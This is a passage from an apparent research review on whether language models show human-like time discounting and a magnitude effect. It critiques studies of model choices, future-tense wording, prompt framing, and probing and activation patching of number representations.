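Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. One set of choices offered a later sum of $25, $55 or $85, after a delay of 7 to 180 days, against a smaller sum today. A second set ran from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, with delays of up to six weeks. The researchers then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

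P(later) = σ(a₀ + a₁d + a₂r)

Here d is the delay, r is the premium for waiting (the later sum divided by the sooner one, minus 1), and σ converts any number into a probability. In a model that discounts the future, a₁ should be negative and a₂ positive, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium.

Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason before answering. For Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on, the fitted premium for waiting fell as the delay grew. The clearest exception was Qwen3 8B, whose premium rose with the delay with or without reasoning, although its implied discounting differed between the two modes.

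The magnitude effect is a fall in the discount rate as sums grow. A model that requires less money for longer waits has no sensible discount rate, so tests for the effect should first check that longer waits raise the amount the model requires.

Tak and colleagues varied the size of the reward, but their formula has no term for it. Adding a third term for size could give a rough estimate of whether models choose to wait more often when the sums are larger. The pairs $19 and $25, $42 and $55, and $65 and $85 suit this test because waiting adds about 31% in each. The second set of choices is less suitable because the premium for waiting rises with the sums, from 17% for the smallest pair to about 43% for the largest, so a model that responded only to the premium would seem more patient about large sums.

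The range of amounts, $25 to $85, is also narrow. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a quarter as wide as the range from $15 to $1,500. Even in people, one experiment with rewards between $2 and $33 found no magnitude effect, so not finding one here would be only weak evidence that models lack it.

### A well-known question and compound interest

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one question, the models had to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People tend to take the $100 in the first choice and wait for the $110 in the second, a switch that fits hyperbolic but not exponential discounting.

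Each model gave 100 answers. Among the four largest, GPT-4 never switched in this way, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did, and Llama 3 70B did in 93% of its answers. The switching conflicts with the preprint's finding that models discount exponentially.

The models may simply differ, or the format of the question may explain the result. The question comes from a widely read 2002 review article, and both halves appeared in the same prompt, so a model could recognise the textbook example and give the textbook answer, even though the instructions told it to treat the two scenarios separately. It could not do this in a study that estimated a discount curve from many unrelated choices.

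The comparisons by model family, size and age pool this question with five others about risk and uncertainty, so they don't show how time preference in particular changes with size. Across all six questions, the large current models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer as people do. They were 21 points more likely than smaller models of the same generation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Google's models were 17 points more likely than OpenAI's to give human-like answers. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the sums were always $100 and $110.

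Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using 14 questions from an international survey. They ran each model 100 times and took its median answer. Two of the questions asked how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The median across the models was $105 for one year and $259 for ten, compared with $200 and $1,000 across the countries and models combined.

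The $259 figure matches the value of $100 invested at 10% a year for ten years, which is $259.37. At least some of the models therefore seem to have used compound interest, although the instructions stated that no calculation was needed. The one-year figure implies a rate of 5%, so the models did not all use the same rate for both questions.

Erdem and Ashok also estimate a yearly discount factor δ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each year of delay. They report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean that rewards gain value with delay. Their own summary table contradicts this. If X is the amount for one year and Y the amount for ten, their formula is

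δ = (X/Y)^(1/9)

The largest X for any model was $110 and the smallest Y was $150, so δ could not exceed 0.97. With the median answers, δ is about 0.90.

The formula also gives a measure of present bias, β = 100/(δX), which is below 1 when someone puts extra weight on immediate money. β is about 1.05 for the median model answers and 0.60 for the combined medians. By this measure, the models did not share people's extra preference for immediate money.

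These questions don't isolate the effect of the reward's size either. The only other question about time was a choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, which changes the sums, the delay and the form of the answer at once.

The survey's lotteries vary the stakes. For a 60% chance of winning $100, $400 or $10,000, the median model would pay $60, $240 or $6,000, which is the expected value each time, so the models' valuations of risky money rose in proportion to the stakes. The combined medians were about $14, $25 and $100, so the price fell from 14% of the prize to 1% as the prize grew. If the models also valued delayed money in proportion to the sum, with one interest rate for all sums, they would show no magnitude effect.

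The evidence for a general magnitude effect in models is therefore thin. If the effect proves common, at least four things besides semantic proximity could explain it.

### Learned arithmetic

Learning to calculate may produce choices that resemble people's. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), tests this with a tiny language model of ten million weights, trained on a million equations and no ordinary language. A typical equation, 0.8·1 + 0.8²·10 = 7.2, discounts two delayed payments and adds them. In one version of the data, each probability and amount appeared about as often as it does in everyday life, so small amounts far outnumbered large ones.

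The researchers then took the choices people faced in two studies, wrote them as equations, and extracted the model's vectors for each option and for the difference between the options. They fitted a regression that used these vectors to predict how often people chose each option. They also tested Llama 3 70B, both by using its vectors and by asking it to choose. The table gives the share of variation in people's intertemporal choices that each method explained.

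| Basis of the prediction | Study of 221 people | Study of 12,906 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, everyday frequencies | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Same model, trained on corrupted answers | 60.7% | 80.1% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, vectors for choices in words | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, its own choices | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 53.4% | 36.1% |

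A model's vectors can therefore predict human choices even if its training data contained no text about money or the future. However, the regression was fitted to human choices, so, like a probe, it does not show that the arithmetic model itself would choose as people do. Correct arithmetic also mattered less than the main result suggests, because the version trained on corrupted answers still explained most of the variation in both studies.

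Llama 3's results are a reason for caution about the proximity hypothesis. In the larger study, its vectors explained 98% of the variation in human behaviour but its own choices explained only 3%, so a model's vectors can match human behaviour closely even when its choices do not.

Learned arithmetic does not readily produce a magnitude effect. When Zhu, Yan and Griffiths reduced the arithmetic model's vectors for positive amounts to a single dimension, the results roughly followed the curve x^0.42, so doubling a sum multiplies its value by about 1.34 whether the sum is $15 or $1,500. The curve had some jumps, which could make choices depend on the stakes, but nobody has tested this. The researchers also rescaled the amounts in both options to fit between 0 and 300. If they did this separately for each choice, they removed the information about stakes that a magnitude effect requires.

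The learned arithmetic explanation, unlike semantic proximity, predicts that the effect will persist when a problem contains no words for time and will change with how often different numbers appear in the training data.

### Absolute and relative differences

Doubling £15 adds £15, while doubling £1,500 adds £1,500, so someone who pays attention to the extra money rather than the percentage will find it more worthwhile to wait for the £1,500 to double. Anvari and colleagues tested this explanation of the human magnitude effect by changing the unit people used to state their price for waiting.

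Their first study had 403 participants in Britain. One group imagined that a tax error had left the government owing them £15 and, in another question, £1,500. They could have the money now or wait three months for a bonus, and they stated the bonus that would make the two options equally attractive. Some gave it in pounds and others as a percentage of the original sum. The other group imagined owing the money and stated a fee for paying late. Three further studies used similar methods.

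Overall, the magnitude effect was smaller when people answered in percentages. The answers were so skewed that the researchers replaced their planned tests with estimates of effect size, but they report that the original analysis led to the same conclusions.

The same attention to extra money would produce the effect in a model, even if the model did not associate large sums with the future. For example, a model that waits whenever it gains at least $1 for each day of delay would take $15 now over $30 in 90 days, but it would wait 90 days for $3,000 rather than take $1,500 now.

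Stating the later bonus as a percentage would help to separate this explanation from semantic proximity. A prompt could offer $1,500 now or "$1,500 plus 100%" in three months. The prompt still contains a large sum, whose closeness to words for the future should still make the model patient. If the model instead attends to absolute differences, the magnitude effect should be smaller, because the bonus is written as 100% at any stakes. A researcher could also use the choices from Tak and colleagues' study, replacing the premium r in their formula with the difference in dollars to see which version fits better.

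The two explanations also lead to different predictions about payments. A model that compares absolute differences would give a $1,500 late fee much more weight than a $15 one, so it would be more likely to pay the larger debt at once. If the semantic closeness of larger amounts to the future instead pushes the model towards the later option, it should be more likely to postpone the larger debt.

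### Errors in difficult calculations

A third explanation is based on Enke, Graeber and Oprea's finding that similar calculations produce a nearly hyperbolic curve even without a delay. One possible reason is that people who are unsure of a value choose one closer to the middle of the range.

Suppose someone who could work out the values exactly would value a payment at 90% of its face value after a month and at 20% after several years. Because she is unsure, she moves each estimate halfway towards 50%, to 70% and 35%. She now seems too impatient over a month and too patient over several years, which is also how hyperbolic discounting differs from exponential discounting.

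This produces a magnitude effect if people calculate more carefully when more money is at stake. If she moves her estimates for a large sum only a quarter of the way, they become 80% and 27.5%. She is then more patient about the large sum than about a small one over a month, but less patient over several years. Semantic proximity predicts more patience about large sums at both delays, so testing a wide range of delays could distinguish the two explanations.

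It is less clear that a model would take more care over large sums. They often have more digits, which may make the calculation harder and the errors larger. If so, the model would be less patient with large sums than with small ones when delays are short, which is the opposite of the magnitude effect.

If errors are the cause, reasoning before answering should help. In Tak and colleagues' study, reasoning generally made choices more consistent, and on gambles it brought Qwen3 4B close to always choosing the higher expected value. But with reasoning, the model still required less for longer delays. Extra calculation may help less with delays because a gamble's expected value can be calculated from the numbers in the question, while the value of a delayed sum also depends on a discount rate, which the question doesn't give.

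Bini and colleagues provide weak evidence for the explanation. They asked models to label each of their answers as intuitive or analytical. On the preference questions, answers labelled analytical were 40 percentage points more likely to count as rational. But the models produced the label along with the answer, so the label may not describe how they reached the answer. A better test would give models the value of each later sum at a stated interest rate and see whether the magnitude effect shrinks.

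### Imitation of people

A model could also have learned the effect from people's answers, from discussions of their biases, or from human ratings during training. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths warn that models may have seen published test questions and that training on human feedback may make them seem more human-like. Bini and colleagues suspect that such feedback partly explains why larger and newer models give more human-like answers to preference questions, but they did not test this. Comparing the same model before and after training on human feedback would test it directly.

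One of their experiments does show that text about human biases can make models more biased. They told the models to act as rational investors, then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings on how people deviate from rational choice. On questions about risk, the summary lowered the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like ones by 20, although the second change was only marginally significant. The models read the summary immediately before answering, so material from months of training might have less influence.

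*Artificial Finance* gives evidence against imitation. Its questions came from a published survey, but the models asked for far less money in return for waiting than people did, and they priced lotteries at their expected value. If they imitate people, they do so selectively. Overall, the models' answers were closest to those of Tanzanians. Erdem and Ashok suggest this could be because East African workers rated answers during training, but they had no data on who rated these models' answers, and the similarity came largely from the questions about risk.

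Imitation of the training text should be strongest on familiar problems, such as the choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and weaker when the amounts, currency and wording are unlike anything in that text. Semantic proximity between sums of money and the future should affect familiar and unfamiliar problems similarly, as long as the model still treats the new amounts as large or small.

For each explanation, the table lists one change that should weaken the magnitude effect if the explanation is correct and one that should make little difference.

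| Explanation | Should weaken the effect | Should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic proximity | Moving large sums away from words for the future inside the model | Stating the bonus as a percentage |
| Learned arithmetic | Changing how often different amounts occur in training | Removing words for time from the problem |
| Absolute differences | Stating the bonus as a percentage | Moving large sums away from words for the future inside the model |
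| Calculation errors | Supplying the discounted values | Replacing the delay with an equivalent calculation |
| Imitation | Using problems unlike those in the training text | Supplying the discounted values |

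## What happens when only the wording changes

Rewording a question without changing the money or the delay keeps the stakes constant, which a test of the magnitude effect cannot do because it must vary the sums. If verbal association shapes choices, a model should answer the reworded question differently.

A different answer would still not prove that semantic proximity caused the change, because new words can change what a question means. Anyone would wait more readily after reading "you will get $10 in a week" than "you may get $10 in a week", because only the first sounds like a promise. A prompt that tells a model to think of the future also more or less tells it which option to pick, and a model that complies is following an instruction, however close its vectors are. The best test would use wording semantically closer to the future without changing the meaning or the task. Few experiments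 do this, though the framing preprint comes close with the hidden-zero effect it reports in models.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages

English normally requires "will" or "going to" in a prediction such as "it will rain tomorrow", while Dutch speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". Linguists say English marks the future strongly and Dutch marks it weakly. *Not When But Whether* reviews research which found that speakers of weak-marking languages save more and smoke less. The economist Keith Chen suggested in 2013 that talking about the future in the present tense makes it feel closer.

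Chen's idea is about the distance between the future and the present, whereas the proximity hypothesis is about the distance between a sum of money and the future. The two can lead to opposite predictions. Under the prompt rule, an obligatory "will" should bring the whole prompt closer to the future and make a model more patient, but Chen's idea implies that it should make people less patient.

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same choices in ten weak-marking and twelve strong-marking languages. The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. Tokens were an imaginary currency, used to keep the unit the same in every language. The later option came one month to three years after the sooner one and added interest of 5% to 200% a year. A separate copy of GPT translated the questions.

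GPT-3.5 chose the later option only 22% of the time. GPT-4 chose it only 16% of the time, but this rose to 34.5% when it explained its reasoning before choosing. Goli and Singh used GPT-4's choices to estimate a yearly discount rate δ, under which a reward r that arrives after d months is worth r/(1 + δ)^(d/12). The table gives their 95% confidence intervals for δ.

| GPT-4's answer | Weak-marking languages | Strong-marking languages |
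|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
| Explanation, then choice | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

At the midpoints of the first row, 100 tokens due in a year are worth about 35 tokens now in the weak-marking languages and 32 in the strong-marking ones. In the second row, they are worth about 44 and 42. The difference between the language groups is much smaller than the effect of asking for an explanation. The difference is also less certain in the second row, where the intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, but a rough calculation from their widths gives a p-value of about 0.1, compared with less than 0.01 for the first row.

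Even the first row is weaker evidence about grammar than its intervals suggest, because grammar varies between languages and there are only 22 of them, some closely related (Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are all in the weak-marking group). When GPT-4 gave only its choice, it took the later option 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. When single languages differ this much, a few of them could produce the gap between the groups for reasons unrelated to the future tense, such as a poor translation or too little training text. The English question also has no future tense in its wording, "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now".

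GPT-4's written explanations don't clearly support a role for grammar either. Goli and Singh sorted them by topic and suggest that the languages differ mainly in attitudes to risk. But risk is usually a reason to take the money early, and it came up about 20% less often in the strong-marking languages, where the model was less patient. Opportunity cost, meaning what one could do with the money in the meantime, fits this lower patience better, because it came up about 14% more often in those languages.

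GPT-3.5 chose the later option about as often at 5% interest as at 200%, although waiting three years would yield 1,157 tokens at the lower rate and 27,000 at the higher one. When both options had the same date, it picked the larger amount 74% of the time, so it had some ability to compare amounts. When the dates differed, the amounts had almost no effect on its choices, but it was still 2.8 percentage points less likely to wait in the strong-marking languages.

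GPT-3.5's choices ignored the size of the sums, so an association that works through size cannot explain the language difference in those choices. GPT-4 did respond to the interest on offer, and both models date from 2023, so ignoring size may be peculiar to one old system. The study also could not test for a magnitude effect, because the sooner sum never changed.

### Bilingual people

The language of a question does seem to affect people's choices. In *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023) recruited people who spoke both a weak-marking and a strong-marking language, such as German and English, and randomly assigned the language of the question. Participants could take $3 today or a larger sum, from $3.05 to $7, in a week. In most statistical models, those who read the question in the strong-marking language required at least 50 cents more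 to wait.

Before statistical adjustment, the two groups looked more alike. In the weak-marking condition, 33% of people accepted $3.05 and 6% refused every delayed offer, compared with 30% and 9% in the strong-marking condition. The adjustment accounts for how well people knew the language of the question, and the strong-marking group had a higher proficiency score (8.15 out of 9, against 7.45).

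The sample also shrank from 6,189 people to 565 after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed a test in either language, gave inconsistent answers or shared an internet address with someone else. The final groups were similar in size, and the result held when any one language was left out, but losing nine in ten people could have created hidden differences between the groups.

A second experiment found a difference in the same direction. Ayres and colleagues asked 598 bilinguals whether to start with an enjoyable task or a tiring one. In the strong-marking language, 67% started with the enjoyable task, compared with 60% in the weak-marking language. The difference appeared only in each person's first choice. Comparing the same people across their two languages showed no reliable difference.

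Their third experiment tested Chen's explanation directly. They asked 570 people to mark the distance between "now" and "later", or between "today" and "tomorrow", on a slider from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.59 in the weak-marking languages and 0.55 in the strong-marking ones. The future therefore seemed slightly further away in the languages that had made people more patient, so a feeling that the future is close can't explain their patience.

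Ayres and colleagues prefer another of Chen's ideas, that strong-marking languages make people think more precisely about when things will happen. People's slider positions did vary less in those languages, but the standard deviation was 0.33, compared with 0.34 in weak-marking languages. That is a very small difference to explain a 50-cent change in the price of waiting.

### Changing only the tense

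Switching a question from German to English changes every word, as well as any cultural habits the language brings to mind. Studies of the future tense itself have had different results.

In *Language and economic behaviour*, Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had English and Dutch speakers complete sentences about the future, such as "It {RAIN} tomorrow", and counted how often each person used a future tense. The same people then chose between smaller sums now and £10 or €10 later. English speakers who used the future tense more often tended to discount later money less, with correlations of −0.20 among 113 people and −0.15 among 301. The researchers found no reliable relationship among Dutch speakers.

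Chen's idea predicts the reverse. The paper's title says that future tense use "causes" less discounting, but the researchers only observed how people spoke, and people who say "will" a lot may differ in other ways that make them patient. The correlations account for 4% and 2% of the variation.

The second of their two studies also shows how easily comparisons between languages can mislead. The typical English speaker's discount rate was about 2.2 times the typical Dutch speaker's, as Chen would expect, but among English speakers, those who used more future tense discounted less. The two groups also came from different survey panels and answered at different times, the English speakers in May 2020 and the Dutch speakers in late 2018. The first study found almost no difference in discounting between English and Dutch speakers.

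Experiments that change only the tense are much cleaner, and they find no effect. Adding "will" to an offer didn't change people's patience in Banerjee and Urminsky's experiments, and Robertson and colleagues count at least eight such null results in all. *Not When But Whether* reports that people also rated an event as equally far off whether they read that someone "arrives later on" or "will arrive later on".

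The human findings conflict less than they appear to. Switching languages may alter people's patience even if changing only the tense does not. The effect Ayres and colleagues found would then come from something other than tense, perhaps cultural associations. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate grammar from the ways each language expresses certainty.

Robertson and colleagues favour certainty as the explanation for their result. In earlier work, people rated statements in the future tense as 70–80% certain and statements with words like "may" as 30–40% certain. If "will" makes a payment sound more reliable, people have a good reason to wait for it that doesn't depend on verbal association.

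A test on models would have the same ambiguity. If adding "will" made a model more patient, the word might have moved the prompt closer to words for the future or made the payment sound more certain. Testing the word "may" could separate these explanations. "You may get $10 in a week" is probably closer to words for the future than "you get $10 in a week" (a researcher could check this in the model's hidden states), but it makes the payment sound less certain. The prompt rule therefore predicts that "may" would make the model more patient, while the ordinary meaning of the sentence suggests the opposite.

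### Telling a model to be future-oriented

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the wording far more bluntly in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They told 12 models "you need to be future-oriented" or "you need to be present-oriented" and gave them eight questions, each offering a choice between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment, due in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to give the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment.

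The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor for the extra three weeks. A model that starts waiting at the second question, where the sooner sum is 19 cents, has a factor of 19/20, or 0.95. They define manipulability as the average factor under the future-oriented prompt minus the average under the present-oriented one. Its maximum is 0.33.

Only two models came near the maximum, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both of which reason before answering. The other ten fell well short:

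- Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial.
- Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers, and GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented.
- The remaining six were GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-chat, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen3.

The abstract says that the study compares the models with a sample of people, but the paper gives no figures for the people, so it is unclear how much the same instructions would change a person's choices.

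The two successes are weak evidence about semantic proximity, because a model that understands the instruction will obey it. The failures are more informative, because if future words in a prompt were enough to push a model towards the later option, "future-oriented" should have had some effect on the other models too. However, those models may have had trouble with the format, which asks for eight comparisons and a one-number answer. The format could also reverse the effect of an association. A higher number means less patience, so a model that links "future" with "later" might name a later question and appear impatient. This could explain GPT-4o's result, though nobody has tested it.

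Some of the other prompts didn't mention time preference. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini became more patient when told they were a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Association could explain both results, but so could common sense, since ministers are supposed to plan ahead and people in a disaster need money now. Telling the models they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe made no difference.

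The explanations that Mazyaki and colleagues collected point to another kind of implied instruction. In one, a DeepSeek model described the questions as a classic experiment and attributed its answer to "a model of common human decision-making". Such explanations are unreliable evidence of how a model reached its answer, but they suggest that a bare question about preferences can work as a request to predict what people would say. A change of wording might then change which people the model imitates.

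### Urgent questions and shorter answers

The clearest discussion of semantic proximity in these studies is about the length of answers rather than money. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions on common sense, mathematics and science. They asked each question once normally and once with an urgent sentence added, such as "I'm in a big hurry right now."

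The models usually wrote less when the user was in a hurry. Answers shrank by an average of 10.6% on the common-sense questions, 8.4% on mathematics and 5.5% on the hardest science questions. The largest reduction was 20.7%, for Qwen2.5 72B on the common-sense questions. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets and rose by up to four percentage points on the hardest.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Words like "quick" and "brief" may lie close together in embedding space, so that an urgent prompt leads to a short answer by association. Or the models may have learned that longer answers take longer to produce. The researchers say that separating the two would require more controlled experiments. A third possibility is that "give me the answer quickly" is a request for a short answer, as most people would understand it. One test would be to keep the urgent sentence but add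 that long and short answers arrive equally fast. If association causes the effect, the answers should still be shorter.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence against a purely verbal explanation. Models searched a grid for a hidden bomb, and every 500 tokens of reasoning took five seconds off the countdown. Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote less at each step as time ran out, but not when they searched for treasure with no time limit. Qwen2.5 72B hardly changed. The instructions stayed the same throughout the countdown, so the closeness of "quick" to "brief" can't easily explain a gradual change. It could do so only if small numbers of seconds are also closer to "brief" than large ones, which is a similar claim to the one about money and the future.

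Wang and colleagues also tested whether models follow an association when stated facts contradict it. They showed models two replies and asked which had taken longer to write. Longer texts usually take longer, but in the hardest version the timestamps showed that the longer reply had finished sooner, while token counts drew attention to its length. Qwen2.5 7B was right only 12.9% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it mostly chose the longer reply. Llama 3.3 70B was right 40.1% of the time and QwQ-32B 99.1%. If choices about money work similarly, a link between large sums and the future should most influence small models that answer without reasoning.

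## Whether the geometry of number size drives a model's judgements

Rewording a question changes many hidden states at once, so it cannot show which of them the model relied on. Researchers can better identify these by changing one property inside the model and keeping the prompt the same. Number size suits such experiments because models must use it to compare numbers, and every comparison has a right answer. If the visible geometry of size does not reliably predict how models compare numbers, the semantic closeness of money to the future is unlikely to predict their choices any better.

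### Encoded and used information

A hidden state affects the answer only through what later layers compute from it. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2.7) for $500 and (1, 3.7) for $5,000, where the second entry is the base-10 logarithm of the sum. If the later layers score the delayed option as twice the first entry and ignore the second, the score is 2 for both sums, even though a linear probe can read the sum perfectly. In general, if the later layers compute r·h from the hidden state h, moving h a distance α along a direction v changes the result by α(r·v). This change is zero when r and v are at right angles, however accurate a probe along v may be. Real layers are nonlinear, so the formula is only approximate.

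Finding unused information in a hidden state is not surprising. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying how language models represent the future, points out that the prompt already constrains everything in the hidden states. Researchers need to discover how a model organises that information and whether it uses it.

Probes can read information from a small model that the model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read three properties, including how deeply the brackets were nested and which open bracket had to close next. Erasing the depth information had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the model's access to the open bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects.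 Replacing certain middle-layer vectors changed the count, although probes could read little about the count from those vectors.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests whether a change to a hidden state changes the answer. A typical experiment on number size has four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states for many numbers at one layer and train a probe to predict each number's logarithm. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v.
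2. Ask the model a question, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, and record the probability of its answer.
3. Run the question again, but replace the hidden state h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the shift. Record the change in probability, Δp.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, since any disturbance might alter the answer, and divide the average size of Δp along v by its average size along the random directions.

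A ratio of 1 means v has no more influence than a random direction. A ratio above 1 is a fairly lenient standard, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any direction the model uses. A stricter control would shift the hidden state along a direction that encodes some other property of the text.

Patching shows whether a change is sufficient to alter the answer. To test whether the model needs the information, researchers have to remove it, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did with grammatical information such as parts of speech. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, removal works only if researchers can erase the property without damaging anything else. Removal can also miss information that the model uses if the model has a second copy elsewhere.

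### Logarithmic distances at 96 out of 96

In the preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli measured the geometry of size in language models, tested the same models' judgements and then patched their hidden states. The two main models were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions.

Cacioli gave the models 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. Each appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and Cacioli averaged its hidden states across the five. Cacioli then measured the distance between every pair of averages at each layer (325 pairs for the numbers) and compared the results with the distances that a logarithmic scale and an evenly spaced one would predict.

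The main analysis covered the last 16 of the 32 layers, which gives 96 combinations of model, layer and type of quantity. The logarithmic prediction fitted better than the evenly spaced one in all 96, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.96. The number of digits explained 8–15% of the variation in the distances between numbers, while logarithmic size explained 55–63%. For durations, a slightly less compressed curve fitted better than the logarithm at nine of Llama's layers and four of Mistral's.

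The results for durations and distances may partly reflect the names of the units. Cacioli wrote short durations in seconds and longer ones in minutes, hours and so on. Two expressions with the same unit but different sizes were more similar than two with the same size but different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes". A model that only grouped durations by unit and ordered the units could therefore appear to represent time roughly logarithmically.

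### The same geometry with different judgements

Cacioli then asked the models to compare numbers in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. To compare the models with people, Cacioli estimated each model's Weber fraction, the relative difference it needs to distinguish two quantities.

Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, had a Weber fraction of 0.18, but its interval extended to 1.53. Even Llama's resemblance to people is limited, because it still made errors in 11% of comparisons when one number was three times the other, a difference far above a 20% threshold. Some of its errors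 probably came from converting expressions such as "three dozen" into numbers.

On durations and distances, both models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, despite their logarithmic geometry. This may not mean that they failed to use information they had, because the questions mixed units. A model might be able to compare durations but fail to convert 200 days into a fraction of a year. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if the hidden states represented units separately. They did, but Cacioli never ran that version.

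The question format may also have caused some failures. Mistral scored 50% on a control task with ordinary digits, such as 47 and 83, because it kept choosing the same position. But both models scored above 97% on digit comparisons in another part of the study, and Mistral scored at least 99.9% in Cacioli's next paper.

Newer models can compare quantities in mixed units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on lengths and masses, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply when they were close. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3 4B's preferences, while two crude cues explained 76%: which number was larger and which unit was larger.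 Patching the parts of the hidden states that encoded differences in number and unit also steered the answers better than patching the parts that encoded each quantity's size.

An offer such as "$550 in 12 months" likewise combines numbers with units. A model could compare two offers using similar shortcuts, even if a probe could recover the exact sums and delays.

### Early and late layers

For the patching experiment, Cacioli trained a probe on the 26 numbers and shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction in 200 comparisons. The planned version used ordinary digits, which the models compared almost perfectly, so the shifts were unlikely to change an answer. The results come from an unplanned repeat of the experiment with the mixed formats.

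| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 percentage points | 4.1 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.1 or 1.1 points | 1.2 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.9 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.1 points | 2.3 |

In Llama, the size direction had a clear effect at layer 5, where the logarithmic geometry was weak. At layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, its effect was barely larger than that of a random direction. Cacioli concludes that the model does not use the layers with the clearest geometry for comparison. Mistral gives less support to this conclusion, because the size direction's effect relative to a random direction's barely fell between the two layers.

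The follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), found a similar decline in Llama with a different direction, the one separating one-digit from two-digit numbers. It measured the model's confidence as the gap between its scores for the two answers. Shifting the hidden states along this direction changed the gap by 0.62 at layer 5, but by only 0.02 at layer 16 and 0.06 at layer 23. The late effects were still 10 to 34 times those of random directions, which suggests that late layers still use the information.

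The shifts themselves may have been weaker in the late layers. In the follow-up, Cacioli made each shift proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe needs smaller weights when hidden states are larger, and hidden states usually grow from layer to layer in models of this kind. The effect of the random directions also fell, from 0.009 at layer 5 to 0.001 at layer 27, as expected if the shifts were getting weaker.

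Alternatively, the model may have already compared the numbers by the late layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) patched models as they solved problems about months, days and clock times. Changing the representation of the inputs had the most effect in earlier layers, while changing the representation of the output had the most effect in later ones. The size of a number could therefore strongly affect the answer even if changing how it is represented in late layers does nothing.

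### A probe that fits anything

The most serious weakness of Cacioli's first patching experiment is the probe. Each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 values. It fitted them perfectly at every layer, and would have done so even if the hidden states contained no information about size.

Suppose each hidden state has only two entries, and a probe must predict 5 from (1, 2) and 7 from (3, 1). Weights of 1.8 and 1.6 fit these targets exactly. If the targets are swapped, weights of 0.6 and 3.2 fit just as well, so the probe can fit even the wrong targets perfectly. With 4,096 weights and 26 values, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and many of them point in very different directions. A perfect fit therefore cannot identify the best layer or the direction the model uses.

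Cacioli acknowledges the problem and offers three safeguards. The first is to find the main direction of variation among the 26 averages with PCA and require positions along it to have a correlation above 0.80 with logarithmic size. The second is to test several layers, and the third is to compare the results with ten random directions.

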